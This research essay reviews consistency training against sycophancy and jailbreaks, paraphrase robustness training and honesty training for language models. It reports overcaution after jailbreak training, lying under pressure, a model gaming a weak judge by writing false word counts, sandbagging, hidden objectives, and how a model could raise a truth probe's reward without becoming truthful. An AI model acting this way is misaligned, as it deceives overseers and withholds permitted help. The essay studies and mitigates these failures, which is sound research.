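Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a question with an irrelevant cue added as it responds to the question alone. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions at Google DeepMind, using questions in which the user favours a wrong option.

In the first version, the original model answers the plain question, and the researchers train it to give the same answer when the cue is present. The second version, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches activations. Its loss is

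average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end, after the cue.

Neither version of consistency training uses correct labels, so if the model gets the plain question wrong, it learns to give the same wrong answer with the cue. Consistency training is also a limited form of robust training, because it uses a fixed collection of cues instead of searching for the worst change to the input.

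Irpan and colleagues trained on three question sets and tested on MMLU. In the table, "Resists" is the share of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong option the user suggested, and "MMLU" is accuracy on the unaltered questions.

| Model | Resists: before | Resists: matching answers | Resists: matching activations | MMLU: before | MMLU: matching answers | MMLU: matching activations |
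|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The four Gemma models became much harder to sway, and their average accuracy rose slightly. This is weak evidence against the prediction, which hardly applies to plain MMLU questions because they contain no user opinion. We would expect flat scores whether or not the models' knowledge depends on brittle patterns in the questions themselves.

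The way the researchers selected results also favours MMLU scores that change little. For each method, they tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best combination of resistance and MMLU accuracy on validation data. A run that gained resistance but lost much accuracy would have been less likely to appear in the table.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception. Matching activations lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 points, well outside the margin of error, but made almost no difference to its resistance. Since the training barely reduced the model's use of the cue, giving up the cue can't explain the drop, which looks more like general damage from fine-tuning.

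Irpan and colleagues also trained models to respond to harmful requests the same way with and without jailbreaks. After it was trained to match its answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% on MMLU, about five points below its original score, assuming the two tests were the same. It also became overcautious, answering 73% of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests in one test set, down from 98%. Some of the lost MMLU points could be refusals, which lower the score even if the model could have answered correctly.

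### Losses caused by the training method

Poor training data can lower accuracy far more than any of these changes. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, instead of on its own answers, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became slightly easier to sway. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the model had depended heavily on whatever the training removed.

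Timing matters as well. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared training on answers that a model had written in advance with training on answers it writes as it learns. In their method, the model in training answers a question that includes a wrong suggestion. A frozen copy of the original model sees the plain question and scores each token y_t of that answer. The training reduces

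log p_new(y_t | question with suggestion) − log p_old(y_t | plain question),

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer.

Across three models, the average rate of adopting the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with the new method and to 11.2% with the older one, which uses answers written in advance. Accuracy on plain questions hardly changed under the new method. The older method lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 points on tests of graduate-level science, instruction following and mathematics, while the new one kept them within about 7 points of the original. Both methods aim to make the model ignore the same suggestions, and the new one did so more fully while lowering scores less. If the losses came from giving up useful brittle cues, we would expect the new method to have lowered scores more.

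Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models on the same data with four methods: matching answers, activations, attention patterns, and rates. Rate matching, a reinforcement learning method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards a model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it.

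The training used only one kind of cue, a suggested answer, and all four methods reduced its effect. The more interesting test used five kinds of cue that the models hadn't seen in training, such as misleading facts and wrongly labelled examples. "Misled" is how often a model chose the wrong option that an unfamiliar cue pointed to, counting only questions the model answered correctly without the cue.

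| Training | Gemma 2 2B: misled | Gemma 2 2B: accuracy without cues | Llama 3.1 8B: misled | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| Matching answers | 42.1% | 40.6% | 42.1% | 53.2% |
| Matching activations | 47.9% | 46.8% | 32.6% | 54.8% |
| Matching attention | 48.6% | 44.4% | 34.8% | 54.0% |
| Matching rates | 28.2% | 45.8% | 18.8% | 59.0% |

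Matching rates gave the most protection against unfamiliar cues, with no loss of accuracy in either model. Accuracy was measured on only 216 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance. Much of Gemma's apparent protection also comes from a bias towards answering D. After training, it chose D on 54% of the questions without cues, and a model that favours D will seldom follow a cue to another letter. Llama kept a clear advantage after correction for this bias.

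Matching answers reduced Gemma's accuracy more than the other methods did. In one run on a separate MMLU test, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 51.2%. A version trained only on the answers, not the question text as well, lost about three points less and resisted unfamiliar cues better. As in Han and colleagues' results, the larger drop in accuracy did not make the model more robust.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own answers to plain questions, without any cues. This produced two-thirds of the improvement on the familiar cue that training on matching answers had produced. Part of the gain in robustness may therefore not come from learning to ignore the cue.

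### When the suggestion is right

A model that ignores a user's suggestion loses a right answer when the suggestion is correct. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models answered wrongly on their own and added a correct suggestion to some prompts and a wrong one to others. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

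Here the trade-off between robustness and accuracy involves a cue that anyone can read, the user's suggestion. Suggestions were right for only 239 of the 1,213 training questions, so a model did well in training by ignoring them. It would do worse with users who are usually right. Training targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct didn't solve the problem, and mostly weakened the training.

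Training a model to ignore a useful cue lowers its accuracy on prompts that contain the cue. If a model's true answers depend on a hidden pattern in ordinary questions, robust training should therefore lower its accuracy on those questions, but only if the training stops the model from relying on that pattern.

These methods may offer only limited protection. The training prompts always placed the suggestion before the question. Matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the suggestion's harmful effect when Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt. They also identified a few attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer. In the trained models, resetting those heads to their values on the plain question corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, much as it had before training. The models had learned to give familiar suggestions less weight, but they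 still used the same mechanism for following them.

### Training on paraphrases

Paraphrases are a better test than user opinions, because every question has a wording that a paraphrase can change. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write rewordings that cause errors, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its rewordings of questions from SimpleQuestions. They then had four models reword each test question eight times, and kept only the rewordings that a judge considered faithful.

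| Test questions reworded by DeepSeek-V3 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions: average accuracy | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| SimpleQuestions: right under every rewording | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| SimpleQuestions: right under at least one | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| PopQA: average accuracy | 15.9% | 17.9% |
| PopQA: right under every rewording | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| PopQA: right under at least one | 26.5% | 24.5% |

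The other three rewording models gave the same pattern. The share of SimpleQuestions items that the model got right under some wordings but not others fell from 36.3% to 17.6%. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.2 points across the eight combinations of test set and rewording model. The gains on PopQA suggest that the model learned more than the phrasing of one dataset.

After robust training, there were fewer questions that the model answered correctly under at least one wording. This could mean that the model lost facts that only certain phrasings could retrieve, but a more consistent model would do worse on this measure even without losing any knowledge. For example, if a model has a 5% chance of guessing right and guesses independently for each of eight rewordings, it has a 34% chance of being right at least once. If it gives the same guess every time, the chance is 5%. Its average accuracy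 is 5% in both cases.

The rise in average accuracy goes against the simple form of the prediction, but several things other than robustness could have caused it. The fine-tuning presumably used correct answers as targets, so it may have taught the model what kind of answer the questions expect. Gains were larger on SimpleQuestions, the source of the training data, than on PopQA. Altered inputs may also help simply by providing more varied examples, as Tsipras and colleagues' results with small training sets suggest. A second model, fine-tuned on the same questions in their original wording, would help separate these effects, but the comparison includes only Qwen3-8B before and after training.

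How a method scores answers can also matter. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. The paper's method instead rewards a model for answering correctly and for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. *RoParQ* (2025) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, selected because models had answered them inconsistently. It fine-tunes models to choose the same option across paraphrases.

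The training by Yu and colleagues also only roughly approximates the min-max objective. Their rewording model had learned to fool Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller and older model than the one they fine-tuned, and it did not search for new weaknesses as Qwen3-8B improved. Full robust training would repeat the search against the current model, which might remove more of the brittle cues but would take more computation.

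Most importantly, all three measures use reworded questions, while the prediction concerns questions as people originally wrote them. A model that relied on the usual phrasing of a question could lose accuracy on that phrasing even as its average across paraphrases improved. Comparing accuracy on the original wording before and after training would show whether this happened.

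## What the evidence implies for honesty training

Robust training is meant to keep a model's answers correct when the wording of a prompt changes. The goal of honesty training is to stop a model from stating what it represents as false, guessing when it lacks the answer, or hiding its mistakes. Like robust training, it can fail when prompts change. A model that learns to be honest only on prompts similar to its training prompts will pass tests built from such prompts and still mislead people elsewhere.

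### What honesty training rewards

One kind of honesty training rewards the model when its statement matches its belief, which the trainer finds by asking a neutral question. Suppose every training prompt that tempts the model to lie casts it as a company's press officer. The model can then get the full reward by saying what it believes whenever it is cast as a press officer, and still lie when it writes grant applications.

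Abstention training rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives zero reward for "I don't know". If the unanswerable training questions are all about obscure people, the model can learn to decline only when a name is unfamiliar. It could still invent papers by Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar.

A trainer can also reward a model for reporting its own errors, but the model might learn to be candid only when the request for a report takes the same form as in training.

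Anyone could see these shortcuts in the prompts, so honesty can be brittle even if no hidden feature is involved.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral prompts, uses about 1,500 scenarios with handwritten pressure prompts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of pressure, which include defending an earlier falsehood, inventing statistics and continuing a draft that contains false claims. Ren and colleagues, who created MASK, avoided prompts that cite new evidence because those might change what the model believes. Among the ten leading models whose rates they list, the share of scenarios in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

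Sensitivity to wording could inflate these rates. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly under 80% of wordings, and the neutral and pressured prompts act like two wordings drawn at random. Its two answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even without any dishonesty. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, which can't detect this sensitivity if the wording stays the same, but for yes-or-no propositions they also ask two questions about related details, which can detect some of it.

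When GPT-4o was asked afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. But a model whose answer had changed with the wording would probably also say it had lied. Instructing a model to be honest is more informative, because the instruction adds no facts. Such an instruction raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points, so some of their false statements probably didn't come from a loss of knowledge.

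Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as 1 − P(lie), so an evasive reply counts as much as an honest one. A reader raised this objection when they announced the benchmark online. No model in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of scenarios, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded or shown no clear belief in at least 27%. Using this score as a training reward could therefore produce a model that avoids the subject.

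In the same announcement, they say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve as models grow, but not that it falls. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used a similar measure on other models and also found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but not consistently more honest.

### Honesty fine-tuning on new formats and pressures

The most direct way to check whether the effects of honesty training depend on a prompt format is to test the model without that format. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on general honesty examples and tested it on five families of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and pressure to cause harm. The best version had an average AUC of 0.864 with plain prompts and 0.884 with prompts that included the honesty instructions and tags from the original method.

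If the model had learned to be honest only when those tags were present, removing them should have lowered performance by far more than 0.02. Transfer to other kinds of misbehaviour was less consistent. With the tags, the model beat the paper's own method, a trained "observer", on sycophancy and harm pressure, but did worse on one other family and on reward hacking, where a model games its task's scoring. The training examples came from a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have weakened the results.

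A second experiment shows why such results need a control. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned models that withhold what they know on censored topics. Some training examples had one turn, usually an honest answer despite a system prompt that encouraged dishonesty. Others had two turns, in which the assistant misled the user and then answered honestly when asked about it. As a control, the researchers used Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers not designed for honesty, and it also produced high honesty scores.

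Ordinary fine-tuning may simply have weakened the earlier training to censor. In that case, a high score after honesty training wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about honesty, and the improvement might not extend to subjects the censorship didn't cover.

Training models to admit errors seems to generalise more widely. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple errors in their own earlier answers, and the models then became more willing to reveal hidden objectives in quite different settings. The paper acknowledges two limits. A system prompt told the models to conceal the objective, which may be a weak incentive. The objectives were also given in the prompt, so the result may not hold for goals that a model acquired in training.

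Consistency training offers another way to extend honesty to new kinds of pressure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) proposes having a model answer plain questions with an instruction to be honest, then training it to give the same answers under pressure. Training would concentrate on prompts where the model had contradicted its own belief. The target answers can be mistaken, since honesty only requires the model to say what it represents as true. The proposal builds on 2024 work by Chua and colleagues, in which similar training also reduced kinds of bias that it hadn't covered.

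There is less evidence about whether honesty training carries over to new languages. A model trained in English to state what it represents as true might fail to do so in Arabic if that information doesn't reach its answer, as in Ahmad and colleagues' tests. Testing models in the language of their honesty training and then in another would show how often this happens.

### Training models to confess

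In OpenAI's method, a model completes a task and then writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the company trained GPT-5 this way, adding the confession step 25% of the time. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the task.

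*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why a model should confess even when it can fool the judge. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance. The trick has a higher expected reward. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, an honest confession has a higher expected reward as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. The judge usually can, because the model only has to point to the trick.

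One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet the accuracy of the confessions kept rising and came close to 100%.

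They then compared confessions before and after training on several kinds of misbehaviour outside the training data. Training made the model more likely to say it had failed an objective as a result of misbehaving, but made little difference when it hadn't misbehaved. The second result matters because a model that confessed to everything would also have produced the first.

The exception was sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Confessions of sandbagging seemed to get worse with training. Most of the apparent failures were borderline because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why.

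The judge doesn't need to know the right answers, so OpenAI can add confessions to all of its ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. This is a good defence against a model that is candid only in prompts that look like safety tests. But the request for a confession has a rigid structure, and Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer the questions people ask without revealing problems they didn't think of.

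Confessions are also less useful for the falsehoods that brittle cues would cause. A model has nothing to confess if a stray token changes what it represents as true. The researchers found that models confessed less often when they were confused than when they broke a rule on purpose.

### How often leading models guess

Abstention can fail even in the strongest models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions without access to tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 English questions on 42 topics. The instructions tell a model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The firm's "hallucination rate", called the guessing rate here, is

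wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined).

This rate leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

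The rate is easy to misread because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess at. Readers can use the firm's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, to work out how many falsehoods each model states.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
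| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

*Per 100 questions, calculated from published scores and rounded.*

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the current standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and rounding could move its guessing rate by about six points either way. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2, so its accuracy is between about 65% and 79%, which implies 12 to 21 wrong answers per 100.

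Fable 5.2 has a much better net score than Argon, 67 to 46, although it states about six times as many falsehoods. Argon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about three times the reward for a right one. Developers could reasonably want different behaviour depending on whether they care mostly about coverage or errors.

### Answering policy or brittle cues

A difference in policy alone can produce a range this wide. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer on 40 of 100 questions, 60% sure on 20, 30% sure on 20 and 5% sure on the other 20, and is right as often as its confidence implies. This table varies only the confidence the model requires before it answers.

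| Answers when at least | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure | 38 | 2 | 60 | 3% |
| 50% sure | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 20% sure | 56 | 24 | 20 | 55% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its accuracy rises from 38% to 56% because some of its guesses are right. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore partly reflects how often the model guesses.

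Results from real models also suggest that the guessing rate depends on policy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort on the same questions. Very small models, which know little, can also have very low guessing rates. LFM3-1.7B is at 8%, and in September Artificial Analysis listed a model with about a billion parameters at 1%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but didn't consistently guess less.

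Brittle features are a poor explanation for the range of rates across models. The benchmark gives every model the same wording, so it doesn't measure how much one model's answers change when the wording changes. Each model could have the same rate whether its answers were perfectly stable or very unstable under paraphrase.

Besides policy, models may differ in how well they can tell what they know. Argon was right in about 96% of its definite answers and Opus 5.5 in about 79%, which could mean that Argon sets a higher threshold for answering, judges its own knowledge better, or both. Some models may also follow the instruction to admit ignorance more closely. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its phrasing might suit related models. If familiar phrasing encourages answers, it could raise OpenAI's rates, but it wouldn't explain why Anthropic's models guess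 about as often.

The instruction is part of the prompt, so a low rate could still be brittle. Argon might guess far more if the sentence about admitting ignorance were worded differently or missing. Running the benchmark with ten versions of that sentence would test this. Rewording the questions would instead test whether a model declines the same ones each time. Jackson and colleagues found that overall scores barely changed over ten repeated runs, but an overall score can stay the same while individual answers change, as happened when Faghih and colleagues paraphrased factual questions.

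### Rewarding a model by a truth probe

If a trainer tries to avoid surface cues by rewarding a model when a probe of its activations classifies its statement as true, the reward can rise without the model becoming more truthful. Training changes the activations as well as the statements, and a change in either can raise the reward.

Suppose a false statement has a probe score of σ(−2), or 0.12. The model could get a higher reward by making a true statement instead. It could also keep the false statement and shift its activations by 4 units along the probe's direction, which would raise the score to σ(2), or 0.88. If it shifted them equally for all statements, the probe's AUC wouldn't change.

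Fine-tuning can change a probe's results even when the fine-tuning objective doesn't include the probe. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained probes to separate honest from dishonest conditions in five models. The best probes had AUCs of 0.725 to 0.838 before the models were fine-tuned, and the AUCs were 0.16 to 0.28 higher afterwards. After fine-tuning, probes trained on TruthfulQA worked almost perfectly on MMLU in four of the five models.

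That looks like a clearer representation of honesty, but the paper cautions that the probes may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning itself. Transfer to MMLU doesn't rule this out, because those traces could appear on both sets of questions. Optimising directly for a probe's score would make the problem worse, especially if the probe already responds to surface changes. A trainer who uses a probe as a reward therefore needs a test of honesty that the training never rewards, preferably one based on what the model says in new situations.

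### What a trainer should do

How much each remedy could help depends on the model. The rough comparison below assumes that both models are as sensitive to rewording as GPT-5 was in Yu and colleagues' tests, where one damaging paraphrase overturned 6% to 10% of correct answers.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses | 12 to 21 | 2 | Reward abstention |
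| Right answers lost to a damaging paraphrase | 4 to 8 | 3 to 5 | Train on varied or worst-case wording |
| Questions not answered correctly | 21 to 35 | 52 | Improve knowledge |

The sensitivity figures come from easier questions and an older model, so the second row could be quite inaccurate. It still suggests that abstention is the larger opportunity for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Argon has few wrong guesses left to remove.

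Varying the wording of prompts is the safest choice while nobody knows whether truthfulness rests on non-robust features. It takes little extra effort, since honesty training needs varied prompts anyway, and it discourages a model from memorising one phrasing. But if truthfulness does rest on such features, random variation may not be enough. Brittle cues in varied wordings could still point to the right answer on average, like the redrawn weak cues in the toy problem, so a model would keep relying on them.

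If the claim that truthfulness rests on non-robust features is true, training on worst-case paraphrases is the best remedy, because it penalizes the model for relying on brittle cues. Giving up these cues can lower ordinary accuracy, so the training is worthwhile only if damaging wordings are likely to come up in use. If the claim is false, the computation is largely wasted, and paraphrases that change the meaning teach wrong answers. The human check of SECA's rewordings showed that this is a real danger. If the claim is partly true, a trainer can limit the search to questions whose answers already vary with wording.

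The case for **rewarding abstention** is strongest if the claim is false, because most falsehoods then come from ignorance or readable cues, and a model can learn to decline without learning any new facts. If the claim is true, abstention depends on brittle confidence, and a model that an altered prompt has made confident of a wrong answer will give that answer instead of declining. A trainer could instead ask each question in several wordings and reward the model for declining when its answers conflict. Right answers must also earn enough reward that the model doesn't learn to decline everything. In the original AA-Omniscience results, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36.

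**Improving knowledge** is the only one of these remedies that lets the model give answers it didn't have before. It may also help if truthfulness rests partly on non-robust features, because an answer the model has learned more firmly is harder to overturn. If truthfulness rests entirely on such features, training should present each new fact in many phrasings, or the model may get it wrong when the wording changes.
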